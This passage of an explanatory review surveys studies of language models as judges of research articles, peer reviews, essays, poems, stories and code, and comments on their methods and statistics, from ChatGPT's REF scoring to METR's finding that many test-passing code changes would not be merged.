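Thelwall and Yaghi (*In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?*, 2024) took up to 200 articles from each of the REF's 34 fields, half from the departments with the highest average REF scores and half from those with the lowest. They gave ChatGPT 4o-mini the REF's scoring guidelines and each article's title and abstract, had it score each article 30 times, and averaged the results. The rank correlation between these averages and the departmental scores was positive in every field except clinical medicine, where it was −0.12. In the other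 fields, it ranged from 0.08 in philosophy to 0.78 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience, and was generally weakest in the arts and humanities. They repeated the clinical medicine test with a partly different set of articles and got almost the same result.

The stand-in lowers the correlation because it treats a department's best and worst articles as equal. Choosing departments from the two extremes raises it, because articles from very strong and very weak departments are easier to tell apart than articles from the middle. The top groups averaged 3.5 stars, about one star more than the bottom groups.

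Thelwall and Yaghi estimated the highest correlation that a perfect judge could get by drawing scores at random from each department's published distribution and correlating them with the departmental averages. ChatGPT came very close to this maximum in many fields, which would mean that it ranked articles almost perfectly without reading past the abstract. Thelwall and Yaghi consider this implausible and suggest that high-scoring departments in some fields may be better at making a case for their work in abstracts.

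Memorisation is another possible explanation, because the departmental scores are public and the articles date from 2014 to 2020. Thelwall has since found that ChatGPT can rarely name an article's department, or even its journal, from the title and abstract, so the model was probably not recalling REF results. It could still recognise the topics and phrasing of well-known research groups without being able to name the groups.

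### Why rankings tell more than scores

A single answer from ChatGPT is usually a whole number, most often three stars, so one run leaves most articles tied. Averaging repeated runs separates them. For example, an article that gets three stars in all 30 runs averages 3.0, while one that gets three stars 25 times and four stars five times averages 3.17 and ranks higher. In most fields, the correlation with the REF rose as Thelwall and Yaghi averaged more runs, though it fell in a few humanities fields.

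Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, used 96,800 REF articles to test why averaging repeated answers works. Repeated runs gradually reveal the probabilities that the model gives to the possible scores. Thelwall and Yang read these probabilities directly from the software and used them to weight an average score, which gave slightly higher correlations than averaging repeated answers. Correlations were much lower when they asked the model to state a percentage for each score, because it was poor at describing the probabilities it used to choose an answer.

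A model's ranking of articles can be informative even when its scores are wrong. Suppose experts would give three articles one, two and four stars, and the model's averages are 2.9, 3.0 and 3.2. The rank correlation is 1, but anyone who rounded the averages to get grades would give all three articles three stars, which the REF describes as internationally excellent. In *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?*, Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd (2025) also concluded from this line of research that the rankings are informative, but advised against using the scores.

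Rankings across fields are less reliable. Compared with the REF panels, ChatGPT scored work in the health and natural sciences too high and work in architecture and sport science too low. Thelwall and Yaghi suspect that quantitative research gets higher scores because it is more definite. If a university used ChatGPT to rank all its staff together, the ranking would partly reflect their fields.

### What a title and an abstract can show

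Thelwall's experiments with full articles gave correlations similar to those from titles and abstracts alone, and sometimes lower. Kousha and colleagues conclude that the scores are "pattern-based guesses rather than genuine evaluations". An abstract says what the authors believe they found but leaves out most of the evidence a reviewer would need to check it, such as the tables, the proofs and the full description of the method. If adding this evidence doesn't improve the ranking, the model is probably making little use of it.

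Thelwall and Yaghi (2024), in *Evaluating the Predictive Capacity of ChatGPT for Academic Peer Review Outcomes*, tested ChatGPT on papers from three sources. Giving it the full text raised the rank correlation between its predictions and the review outcomes from 0.38 to 0.46 for ICLR, a machine learning conference, and from 0.00 to 0.09 for F1000Research, a publishing platform. For the journal SciPost Physics, the effect differed between quality criteria.

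A good guess from an abstract has some value, because abstracts often contain facts that bear on a study's rigour, such as whether it was a randomised trial with 10,000 patients or a survey of 40 students. Experts' scores may depend partly on the same facts. But the guess fails whenever the abstract misrepresents the quality of the article, as when it makes bold claims based on a faulty analysis.

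The REF also asks each department to write a statement about its research environment, including its staffing, income and facilities. Kousha and colleagues had ChatGPT 4o-mini score 1,872 of these statements, and its scores had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the panels' scores in 27 of the 34 fields. Like the model, the panels were judging a department's description of itself, and an official review of the previous REF reported that panels had found it hard to separate the quality of an environment from the quality of the writing about it. The model and the panels could have agreed closely because both were responding to the writing.

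### Complex style and claims of novelty

If a model is guessing from abstracts, the way people write them could affect its scores. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, tested this on 99,277 REF articles, using the average scores of three ChatGPT models. They measured each abstract's reading difficulty with the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which is based on sentence length and syllables per word. Harder abstracts had significantly higher ChatGPT scores in 23 of the 34 fields. They had significantly higher departmental scores in only nine, and significantly lower ones in six, including education and several humanities subjects. Length had no consistent effect. Longer abstracts tended to get lower ChatGPT scores in clinical medicine (a correlation of −0.31) and higher ones in history (0.22).

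Departmental averages weaken any link between an article's style and its quality, so they could make the experts look less sensitive to style than they are. Kousha and Thelwall therefore repeated the comparison on 3,000 individually scored articles from six health and life science fields. In all six, sentence length correlated more strongly with ChatGPT's scores than with the individual scores. In clinical medicine, for example, the correlations were 0.31 and 0.15. However, the individual scores were Thelwall's own estimates of what the REF would have given, so this check relies on one reader.

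Kousha and Thelwall suggest that the model's preference for elaborate language comes from its training corpus. The model may have seen many weak, plainly written manuscripts by hopeful authors, or a lot of older writing in which people admired elaborate language. Either way, it would have learned a real association that misleads it when it judges an excellent article written in plain language.

*Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) checks abstracts for 282 phrases such as "the first attempt" and "an innovative approach", and finds at least one in 17.5% of them. ChatGPT scored those abstracts about 0.08 to 0.11 points higher on the four-point scale, depending on the broad area of research. In the health and life sciences, the difference was 0.116 for originality, 0.023 for significance and 0.002 for rigour. ChatGPT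 also tended to rank these articles higher, relative to their departments' REF scores, in 33 of the 34 fields.

A good judge might well produce the same pattern, because an article that reports the first evidence of something may really be more original without being more rigorous. Both style studies compare existing articles, so neither can separate the effect of the wording from that of the research. That would require rewording articles without changing the research they report.

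### King and Worthington's comparison of reviews

A reviewer's written comments can be useful even if the reviewer's score is poor. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared comments instead of scores. Gary King directs Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, which runs rapidPeer, a service that pays outside experts well to write detailed reviews of draft papers before authors send them to a journal. Reviewers and authors do not know each other's names. The study used all 124 eligible papers submitted to the service between 2019 and 2026. Ten papers had two human reviews and the rest had one, for a total of 134. These reviews were unusually good. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated theirs as high or very high quality, and former journal editors said the reviews were among the best they had seen.

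Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed every paper twice. In the "matched" version, it received the paper and the same instructions as the human reviewers, and had no tools. In the "tuned" version, it received a prompt written for this task and searched the web about 12 times per review.

The main judge was GPT-5.5, chosen because it comes from a different company. Before seeing any reviews, it decided which of seven topics, such as methods or figures and tables, applied to each paper. It then chose the better review overall and on each topic, and scored each review from 0 to 10. A review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it in both orders (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). Three former editors of leading journals separately compared ten randomly chosen pairs, without knowing that a model had written one review in each. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human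 Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) gives the editors' result.

| Judge | What the judge compared | Result for the model's review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 134 pairs, without the paper | Preferred in every pair |
| GPT-5.5 | 134 pairs, with the paper | Preferred in at least 132 pairs |
| Three former editors | 10 pairs each | Preferred in 26 of 30 judgments |

King and Worthington report that the model's review ranked higher in 87 to 100% of pairs, a range that includes the results for separate topics. The lowest figure, 87%, comes from the editors (26 out of 30).

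A perfect record from GPT-5.5 is hard to interpret by itself, because a judge that always preferred machine-written text would also have one. Choosing a judge from another company rules out the most direct form of self-preference, but models from different companies still learn from much of the same public text. King and Worthington tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the model's style. According to Turner, the model's reviews kept their advantage both in this test and when the comparison included only reviews of similar length.

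These controls make it unlikely that polish or length alone explains the result. They don't test every shared preference, because rewriting a review changes its wording but not its points. If both models learned the same idea of what a good review should discuss, GPT-5.5 would still prefer Claude's choice of points.

The editors' 30 judgments provide a check from outside the models, but a small one, because they cover only ten pairs. King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the papers. The model's reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews and cited no invented sources. This check is stronger evidence than a preference, because a statement such as "the paper never reports its sample size" is either true or false. But it doesn't measure importance, and a review could be entirely accurate and still miss the paper's main flaw.

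*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects objections from several readers of King and Worthington's paper and its appendix. One is that almost all the papers in the set were quantitative, although King and Worthington say it includes purely qualitative studies. Another is that a language model generated the dimensions on which the judge compared the reviews, and nobody checked them against dimensions drawn up by people. This weakens the results for separate topics more than the editors' overall choices. Critics also thought the editors were probably not specialists in the papers' subjects. A non-specialist can tell whether a review is clear and thorough, but may not notice that its main criticism is mistaken.

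King and Worthington did not measure whether authors who followed the reviews ended up with better papers, or what would happen if journals in general switched to reviews by models.

### Two journal comparisons with opposite results

King and Worthington cite two other studies from 2026 that compared human and machine reviews of the same manuscripts. Rajakumar and colleagues found that human reviewers of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, a medical journal, raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors rate reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing which ones models had written. The editors gave better marks to the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini than to the human reviews on five of the seven criteria.

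The two results are less contradictory than they seem, because the studies measured different things. The *BMJ Open* study examined what the reviews contained, while in the cardiology study editors judged how good the reviews were. A review can cover a narrow range of points and still impress an editor by making them clearly. Klotzbücher and colleagues cite the *BMJ Open* study as evidence that machine reviews focus less on interpretation and originality. An editor reading one review at a time could easily miss that kind of gap, which becomes visible across many reviews. The studies also used different models and journals, so the disagreement can't be attributed to any single cause.

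### Helping an author and choosing between papers

A review can help an author improve a paper and help an editor decide whether to publish it. The rapidPeer service is for improving papers. Its instructions tell reviewers to be comprehensive and helpful, and not to focus on whether the paper suits a particular journal. Turner, who has argued that people should continue to judge novelty, takes the study as evidence that models can do more of the work of improving papers, but not that they should decide what to publish.

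Finding faults in papers and choosing which paper to accept need different abilities. Suppose one paper has eight fixable faults and an important result, and another has a single fault and a trivial result. A reviewer who finds all nine faults has helped both authors, but to tell the editor which paper to accept, the reviewer must also weigh each result against the faults and use the same standard for both papers.

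*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) tested the second job on finance papers presented at major conferences in 2024. GPT-4o read each paper four times, scored its originality, significance, correctness and clarity of writing, and gave it an overall score. Lu and colleagues then checked which papers appeared in one of the three leading finance journals within two years. The model's training data ended before the conferences, and it answered that it did not know the outcome for 90% of the papers, even when given the authors' names.

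A paper whose overall score was one standard deviation higher was 44% more likely to be published, or 2.9 percentage points above a base rate of 6.5%. This estimate controls for the authors' schools, publication records and editorial experience. Only the scores for correctness and exposition predicted publication, not those for originality and significance. This held when the model was given a guide for referees that stresses importance, when the newer GPT-5 did the scoring, and when GPT-4o scored 41 accounting papers.

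Lu and colleagues conclude that models can check whether research is correct but not whether it is important. Both claims go somewhat beyond the data. Only about 18 of the 276 papers in the main analysis (6.5%) were published in the three journals, too few to rule out a modest link with originality. A model may also give a high score for correctness because it responded to signs of careful work that good papers usually show, without checking the analysis itself. Tests with deliberately planted errors are useful for this reason.

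The editors' decisions are also an imperfect standard. Lu and colleagues note that human referees disagree widely about importance and that journals have rejected papers that later became classics. A model that rated such a paper highly before its importance was recognised would be marked wrong in this test. The pairwise method of Zhang and colleagues, which picked conference papers that later drew more citations, does not rely on editors, but citations favour fashionable topics and well-known authors.

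## Agreement with readers on books, stories and essays

Unlike a research article, a novel has no conclusion that a referee can check against the analysis. A ranking of novels can still be tested by how well it predicts how much one particular reader will enjoy each book, how much readers will enjoy it on average, or what experienced editors would think of it. A model judge may do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

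Psychologists who study creativity usually rely on experts to judge it. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes the definition behind their standard method, the Consensual Assessment Technique: a product is creative "to the extent that expert raters independently agree" that it is. The raters work alone and receive no criteria. In a 2004 study cited in the same paper, Baer, Kaufman and Gentile found very high agreement on teenagers' essays, poems and stories. Book prize judges, by contrast, usually talk to each other and often define their own criteria along the way, according to the novelist Rebecca Makkai, whom the paper also quotes.

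### How much readers agree about books

*Are some books better than others?* (Rosenbusch and Korthals, 2025) measured agreement among ordinary readers using 624,320 reviews from Goodreads, a website where people rate books from one to five stars. Of these, 566,121 were star ratings, covering 49,674 books, and 58,199 were written reviews. Differences between books accounted for only 3.5% of the variation in star ratings. Differences between readers, some of whom rate everything generously, accounted for 30%. The remaining 66% came from particular readers' reactions to particular books and from chance.

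Rosenbusch and Korthals conclude that a rating can carry up to ten times more information about the reviewer than about the book, and that a stranger's opinion is no guide to what you will enjoy. The ratio is a little misleading as an argument against rankings, because a reader who gives every book five stars adds to the differences between readers without favouring any book. The 66% matters more, because it includes real differences in taste.

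An average over many readers can be stable even when individuals hardly agree, because their differences cancel out and the small difference between books remains. If n randomly chosen readers rate each book independently, the reliability of the average is

3.5 / (3.5 + 96.5/n)

This is the expected correlation between the averages of two separate groups of n readers. It is 0.035 for single readers, about 0.5 for groups of 27, and 0.97 for groups of 1,000. Two groups of 1,000 readers would therefore rank the books almost identically. But even the exact average would have a correlation of only √0.035, or 0.19, with one reader's rating. A model that predicted the average perfectly could help a publisher choose books for a large audience, but would be of little use to someone choosing a novel to read.

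Experienced reviewers agree with each other more than ordinary readers do. Among the 5,464 users who had rated more than ten books and written more than five reviews, differences between books accounted for 7.7% of the variation in ratings. By the same formula, the average rating from about 12 of these reviewers is as reliable as the average from 27 ordinary readers.

The books in the study were professionally published, so editors had already rejected most of the manuscripts that nearly everyone would dislike. Differences in quality are probably larger among unsolicited manuscripts, and readers would agree more about them. A wide range of ability may also help explain why experts agreed so closely about teenagers' writing.

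### Philosophy Bear's essay contest

*What if self-promotion didn't matter anymore?* (Philosophy Bear, June 2026) proposed testing whether a model could predict the average verdict of a blog's readers. *I've Solved Content Discovery!* reports the results. The test used 57 essays, all under 8,000 words, from a 2025 contest on Scott Alexander's blog *Astral Codex Ten*, in which people reviewed anything except books and readers voted. The sample contained five finalists, two honourable mentions, 30 others from the top 50, and 20 picked at random from the rest.

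Claude Haiku and Claude Opus each scored every essay in ten paired matches, and Philosophy Bear averaged the two models' rankings. The averaged ranking had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the readers' ranking. Its top five included four of the five finalists, while a random five would have included fewer than one on average. The other finalist, an essay on early-stage clinical trials, came 19th. Philosophy Bear suspects that readers liked it more than the models did because many readers have a medical background.

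The sample contained no winners, because each winning essay was too long or its author had withdrawn it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models could pick out the best entries. Philosophy Bear knew only a range of ranks for 27 of the essays. For example, the finalists were somewhere in places 1 to 5, and the 20 random entries were somewhere in places 38 to 57. The analysis looked for the correlation that made these ranges most probable, which requires assumptions about how the unknown ranks are distributed. Even with exact ranks, a correlation of 0.76 on 57 essays would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.85. After seeing Haiku's results, Philosophy Bear decided to add Opus and average the two models, which may have made the correlation somewhat too high.

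The models' training data may also have included information about the contest. Philosophy Bear thinks this unlikely, because automated tools could not download the essays and Opus's explanations of its predictions never mentioned the results. But Astral Codex Ten's *Non-Book Review Contest 2025 Winners* had already announced the outcome, and the second-placed review had drawn 712 public comments by then. Philosophy Bear plans to repeat the test on a contest that is still running, which would rule out this possibility.

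Shortly before publication, Philosophy Bear asked Opus to defend a low score and discovered that a software error had joined four essays in one file. A search found 14 faulty files, five of which were only cut short. The 14 included all the essays on which the models and readers had disagreed most. Philosophy Bear reran the affected essays, added two that the first selection had missed, and dropped two more that turned out to be faulty. Any remaining faulty files would probably lower the correlation, since a model can't judge an essay it hasn't received intact.

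### The correction to 0.80

Philosophy Bear also gives a corrected correlation of 0.80. A correction is reasonable because disagreement among voters limits any judge's correlation with them, as it does with reviewers of research articles. The standard method divides the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability of the human average. Philosophy Bear assumed that about 32 people rated each essay and took a reliability of 0.5 from earlier studies of grant and book reviews.

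If 0.5 is the reliability of one rater, the average of 32 raters is much more reliable:

(32 × 0.5) / (1 + 31 × 0.5) = 16 / 16.5 = 0.97

The square root of 0.97 is 0.985, and 0.76 / 0.985 is 0.77, not 0.80. If 0.5 were the reliability of the whole average, the correction would give 0.76 / 0.71, or 1.07, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. The table shows the results for other values of one rater's reliability.

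| Reliability of one rater | Reliability of the average of 32 | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.077 (practised Goodreads reviewers) | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 0.035 (all Goodreads users) | 0.54 | 1.03 (impossible) |

A corrected figure of 0.80 requires a one-rater reliability of about 0.22. That is plausible, and Philosophy Bear suspected that 0.5 was too high. But nobody has measured this reliability for this contest, so the uncorrected 0.76 is the safer figure.

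### Predicting votes and judging quality

In a further test, Philosophy Bear told Opus which contest the essays came from and asked it to predict how they would do with that blog's readers. These predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the actual ranking, higher than when Opus was asked to judge quality.

One explanation is that the new prompt asked Opus to predict the vote, and the correlation measures how well its scores match the vote. Suppose an essay on drug trials and an essay on an old television set are equally good. A judge of quality should give them the same score, but someone predicting the vote should score the drug-trial essay higher if many of the voters are doctors. The evidence for an improvement is weak. The difference had a p-value of about 0.1, meaning a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten if the two prompts worked equally well. The new prompt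 also told Opus to write an assessment of each essay before scoring it, which the original did not, so the gain could have come from the extra reasoning.

Predictions of the audience's scores also correlated, at about 0.35, with how stereotypically masculine an essay's content was. The readers' actual ranking showed no such relationship, and Opus had shown no clear preference of this kind when judging quality. Philosophy Bear suspects that the predictor is better at forecasting the contest but worse at giving essays the scores they deserve.

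*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) used votes on a much larger scale. Its test contains 2,480 pairs of stories that people wrote in response to prompts on Reddit. In each pair, the story posted later had clearly more upvotes, despite having had less time to collect them. Fein and colleagues also balanced the pairs so that a judge couldn't succeed by always choosing the longer story. They tried several ways of prompting the models, including asking which story would get more upvotes, and kept the most accurate prompt for each model family.

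Ordinary chat models picked the more popular story in 58% to 73% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. Much smaller models that Fein and colleagues trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%, so training on this audience's past preferences helped more than general ability. When a trained model had to explain its choice first, its accuracy fell to 72%, which gives reason to doubt that reasoning alone explains Philosophy Bear's gain.

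Upvotes also depend on humour, timing and the author's reputation, as Fein and colleagues acknowledge. To test whether their best model had learned something more general, they had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write new stories and asked 46 paid online workers to compare the stories the model ranked highest with those it ranked lowest. The workers preferred the higher-ranked stories only 56% of the time.

### Poems ranked by where they appeared

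Researchers can also compare a model's judgments with editors' decisions. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues, 2025) uses 90 poems from an earlier study by Lamb and colleagues. Thirty came from *Poetry*, a leading magazine, 30 from magazines that pay $5 to $10 a poem, and 30 from an online forum for beginners, where they had received no positive feedback. The paper treats that order, from best to worst, as the correct ranking of the three groups.

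In the earlier study, non-experts' ratings of quality had a rank correlation of −0.33 with the standard, because they tended to like the beginners' poems best. Only their ratings of novelty had a clearly positive correlation, at 0.38. When Sawicki and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rank the poems by quality in groups of 15, the correlation was 0.87, and GPT-4o reached 0.82. Claude's correlation fell to 0.57 when it ranked all 90 poems at once.

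The models therefore agreed with the editors far more than the non-experts did. The same model rankings would have looked like failures if the standard had been the non-experts' taste. The test also doesn't show which features of the poems the models responded to. *Poetry* and a beginners' forum differ in style as well as quality, and a model could sort most of the poems by recognising the kind of verse each publishes. The models may also have seen some of the published poems in training.

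### Professional writers as the standard

The best-known early study gave a very different result. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) took 12 short stories from *The New Yorker* and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each write a story of similar length for each plot. Ten experts, including creative writing teachers and literary agents, read the 48 stories without knowing who had written them. Three experts judged each story on 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether its ending worked or its language was original. The *New Yorker* stories passed 85% of these tests, and the models' stories passed between 9% and 30%.

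The same three models then answered the questions themselves. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. The models' average kappa with the majority of experts over the 14 questions was between −0.01 and 0.04. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.41 on single questions, and their counts of the tests each story passed had a correlation of 0.69. The large gap between the *New Yorker* stories and the others probably made it easier for the experts to agree, but the models missed even that gap.

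Those models are now several generations old, so the result doesn't describe what current ones can do. A later test with stronger judges still found a large difference between expert and popular taste. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) compared stories of about five sentences by 60 people and 60 models. Non-experts and three model judges (versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4) rated the models' stories as more creative, but two experts, graduate students with creative writing experience, did not. The non-experts' and models' ratings depended mostly on linguistic complexity, such as the number of words, while the experts' ratings depended more on complexity of meaning.

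People differ in a similar way when no model is judging. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts preferred a human writer's passage in 83% of comparisons with a model that had only been given examples to imitate. Lay readers preferred the human's passage in 44%, and often explained their choices by saying that a text "flows well" or was easier to follow. When the model had received further training on an author's books, both groups preferred its writing, experts in 62% of comparisons and lay readers in 69%. Experts and lay readers can therefore disagree on one set of texts and agree on another, and the results of testing a model judge will depend on which texts the test includes.

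*Beyond Correctness* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, uses 1,800 pairs of machine-written texts in English and Chinese, in genres from poetry to advertising. The two texts in each pair are about equally long and free of obvious errors, which removes the easier clues to which is better. Eleven annotators, trained for eight hours, scored the texts for creativity, style and emotional effect. A pair counted only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text. Fourteen general-purpose models, including Claude 4 Opus and OpenAI's o3, agreed with the annotators on 54% of pairs on average. The best reached 69% in English.

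RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a small model built to compare answers, scored 82% in English and 73% in Chinese. *Beyond Correctness* attributes the model's success to reasoning before it chooses, but two similar models that also reason first scored between 50% and 63%. Two other specialised models have identical English results in seven of eight genres, which suggests a copying error in the data. The low average for general-purpose models is better supported because it comes from 14 models. They may do better on Reddit stories because the stories there differ from each other in more obvious ways, such as whether the plot makes sense.

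A model trained on readers' votes can also fail to match experts' preferences. Fein and colleagues tested their best Reddit-trained model on five other collections of writing comparisons, most of them labeled by experts. It scored between 47% and 54% on four of them, including 47% on comparisons drawn from *Art or Artifice?*, and 67% on the fifth. These collections contain mostly machine-written and edited text rather than stories by people, which may explain part of the drop.

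*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal workings of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, as well as the scores they gave, when they judged news summaries that both experts and crowd workers had rated. The models agreed moderately with the experts on coherence, factual consistency and relevance (Krippendorff's alpha from 0.48 to 0.64). They disagreed with the experts on fluency, with an alpha of −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen, and so did the crowd workers (−0.39).

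Haldar and colleagues then trained a simple statistical model to predict the experts' fluency ratings from Gemma's internal activity just before it gave a score. On summaries it had not been trained on, its alpha was 0.56. Gemma's internal activity therefore contained information about fluency that its score didn't reflect. Part of the improvement may come from the statistical model learning how these particular experts used the scale, or recognising source articles and summarising systems that appeared in both the training and test sets.

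### Consistent scores without human readers

Some studies of literary judging use no human ratings and offer consistency as evidence. Otsuka (2025), in *Subjective Evaluation Profile Analysis of Science Fiction Short Stories*, had six models score ten new stories seven times each. Notebook LM gave exactly the same scores every time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rankings were almost unrelated from one session to the next (an average rank correlation of 0.10). Gemini's rankings were too unstable to use, but the experiment doesn't show whether Notebook LM's were any good.

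Wang and Zhou (2026), in *SAGE*, had GPT-5-mini score 100 short stories from 1 to 5 for cultural representation, emotional depth and philosophical depth. Fifty were classics by writers such as Chekhov and Kafka, 30 came from old pulp magazines, and 20 were machine-written. One evaluator scored each story in five rounds, reviewing its own work, and another scored it independently. The two agreed more than 94% of the time, a reliability that Wang and Zhou describe as comparable to that of expert literary criticism. The classics averaged 4.02, the pulp stories 3.85 and the machine-written stories 2.83.

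Both evaluators were GPT-5-mini with different instructions, so they share any mistaken preference that model has. They counted as agreeing if their scores were within half a point, which is about three times the gap between the classics and the pulp stories. The pulp stories' scores for emotional depth had a standard deviation of 0.24. If two evaluators gave those stories unrelated scores with that spread and the same average, they would agree by this rule about 86% of the time.

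Wang and Zhou also ran the evaluation with only each story's title and author, and told the model to rely on what critics had written about it. The average score was 3.72, compared with 3.74 when the model read the text without the title or author. Wang and Zhou suggest that reading a story and recalling its reputation may lead to the same sound judgment, but they accept that the model could also have recognised famous works from their style. Similar averages don't show that individual stories got similar scores, and the 20 machine-written stories had no body of criticism for the model to recall. Wang and Zhou say comparison with professional critics is still essential.

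## Tests with a known answer: running code and finding errors

Readers' votes and experts' scores are opinions, and the people who give them may share the model judge's preferences. Running a program, or planting an error in an article, gives a check that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. A judge that favors familiar-looking text will do well on such a test only if that text also happens to be correct.

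These tests only partly avoid using language models to check language models, because researchers often have models write the program's tests, choose which errors to plant and decide whether a review has found them.

### Judging programs without running them

The most reliable way to check a program is with unit tests, which run it on sample inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. Running huge numbers of programs takes time and equipment, so developers would like a model that can recognise a correct program by reading it. They can test such a model by comparing its judgments with the unit test results.

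In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models write several solutions to programming competition problems. They ran every solution and labelled it good if it passed all the unit tests and bad otherwise. They then showed a model judge one good and one bad solution to the same problem and asked which was correct. Other pairs contained two repairs of a faulty program, or two proposed unit tests, one of which had a wrong output. Twenty-six judges answered 5,352 questions, with each pair shown in both orders. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the judges.

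| Judge | Solutions | Repairs | Unit tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 85 | 79 | 82 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79 | 83 | 77 | 80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71 | 72 | 54 | 66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58 | 66 | 53 | 59 |
| Self-Taught-70B | 57 | 60 | 52 | 56 |

Guessing would give 50%. The top three are "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Self-Taught-70B is almost nine times the size of Qwen3-8B, and Meta trained it specifically as a judge, yet it did little better than guessing. Jiang and colleagues suspect that another specially trained judge, RM-R1, fell short because the data for training judges contain little code and mostly reflect general human preferences, which don't teach a model whether a program works.

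All these judges date from 2024 and 2025, and their scores also depend on how hard the problems are. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to perfect on programming problems from JudgeBench, an older benchmark.

Accuracy differed by up to 14% depending on whether the correct solution came first or second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet consistently favoured the second, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy changed least. The order effect is more harmful when a judge has to pick one solution from several. In another test, Jiang and colleagues had models write five solutions to each problem and counted a success only if the judge preferred a correct solution to every incorrect one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 82% of the time on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 42% of the time on its own programs. The difference may arise because a stronger programmer makes subtler mistakes.

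Single scoring worked badly because the judges gave both solutions the same grade about half the time. Qwen3-14B, for example, scored the correct solution higher in 45.5% of pairs, the wrong one higher in 7.6%, and tied on the rest. With ties broken at random, its accuracy would have been 69%, close to its 72% in pairwise comparison.

### Comments that the computer ignores

Deleting a program's comments, which are notes for human readers, or consistently renaming its variables does not change the program's behaviour. A judge that worked out exactly what the code does would give the same verdict before and after either change.

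Jiang and colleagues deleted the comments from the competition solutions, and the average accuracy of 12 judges fell from 70.3% to 69.3%. The decline was small and uneven, though they call it significant. RM-R1-14B lost about three points, while Claude 4 Sonnet gained more than one. When the judges saw the whole original reply, including any explanation around the code, average accuracy rose to 71.4%.

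Accurate comments also help human programmers follow code, so this experiment doesn't show that presentation misleads the judges. Adding false comments to faulty programs would test that more directly. One successor to *CodeJudgeBench*, *Bias in the Loop* (2026), audits model judges in software engineering. It concludes from earlier studies that such judges can approximate human preferences on average, but their decisions depend on the model, the task format and the prompt wording.

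### Code that passes its tests

An answer key based on unit tests treats all passing programs as equally good. Here are two functions that take the number of a month, from 1 to 12, and return how many days it has in an ordinary year:

```python
def days_a(m):
    lengths = [31, 28, 31, 30, 31, 30, 31, 31, 30, 31, 30, 31]
    return lengths[m - 1]

def days_b(m):
    return 28 + (m + m // 8) % 2 + 2 % m + 2 * (1 // m)
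```

Both functions give the right answer for all twelve months, so no unit test on those inputs can distinguish them. A programmer who later has to handle leap years can easily see that February's 28 is the second number in the first function's list, but changing the 28 to 29 in the second function adds a day to every month. The programmer would have to work out the second function's arithmetic before changing it, and most projects would reject the function for that reason.

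METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often this happens with real software. METR evaluates AI systems, and a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problem reports from open-source projects, with unit tests to check each fix. METR recruited four maintainers from three of those projects, where they decide which changes to accept. They reviewed 296 changes by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know which changes came from models.

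On average, the rate at which maintainers would have accepted the model's changes was 35 percentage points lower than the rate at which those changes passed the tests. Part of that gap comes from the maintainers, who also rejected about 32% of the human changes. METR corrected for this by dividing the maintainers' acceptance rates by 68%, so that a rate of 34% counts as 50%. This reduced the gap to 24 points, but the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

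Many of the refusals were about quality, such as poor style or disregard for the project's conventions. The maintainers also found changes that had passed the tests but broke other code or failed to solve the reported problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests can also reject valid solutions if they were written for one particular fix. This seemed to be rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found a valid change for only one problem.

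The models had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest was Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 2025. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults, so the figures aren't an upper limit on what models can do. But they show that a judge with a perfect score on *CodeJudgeBench* could still approve many changes that maintainers would refuse.

### Sensitivity and specificity

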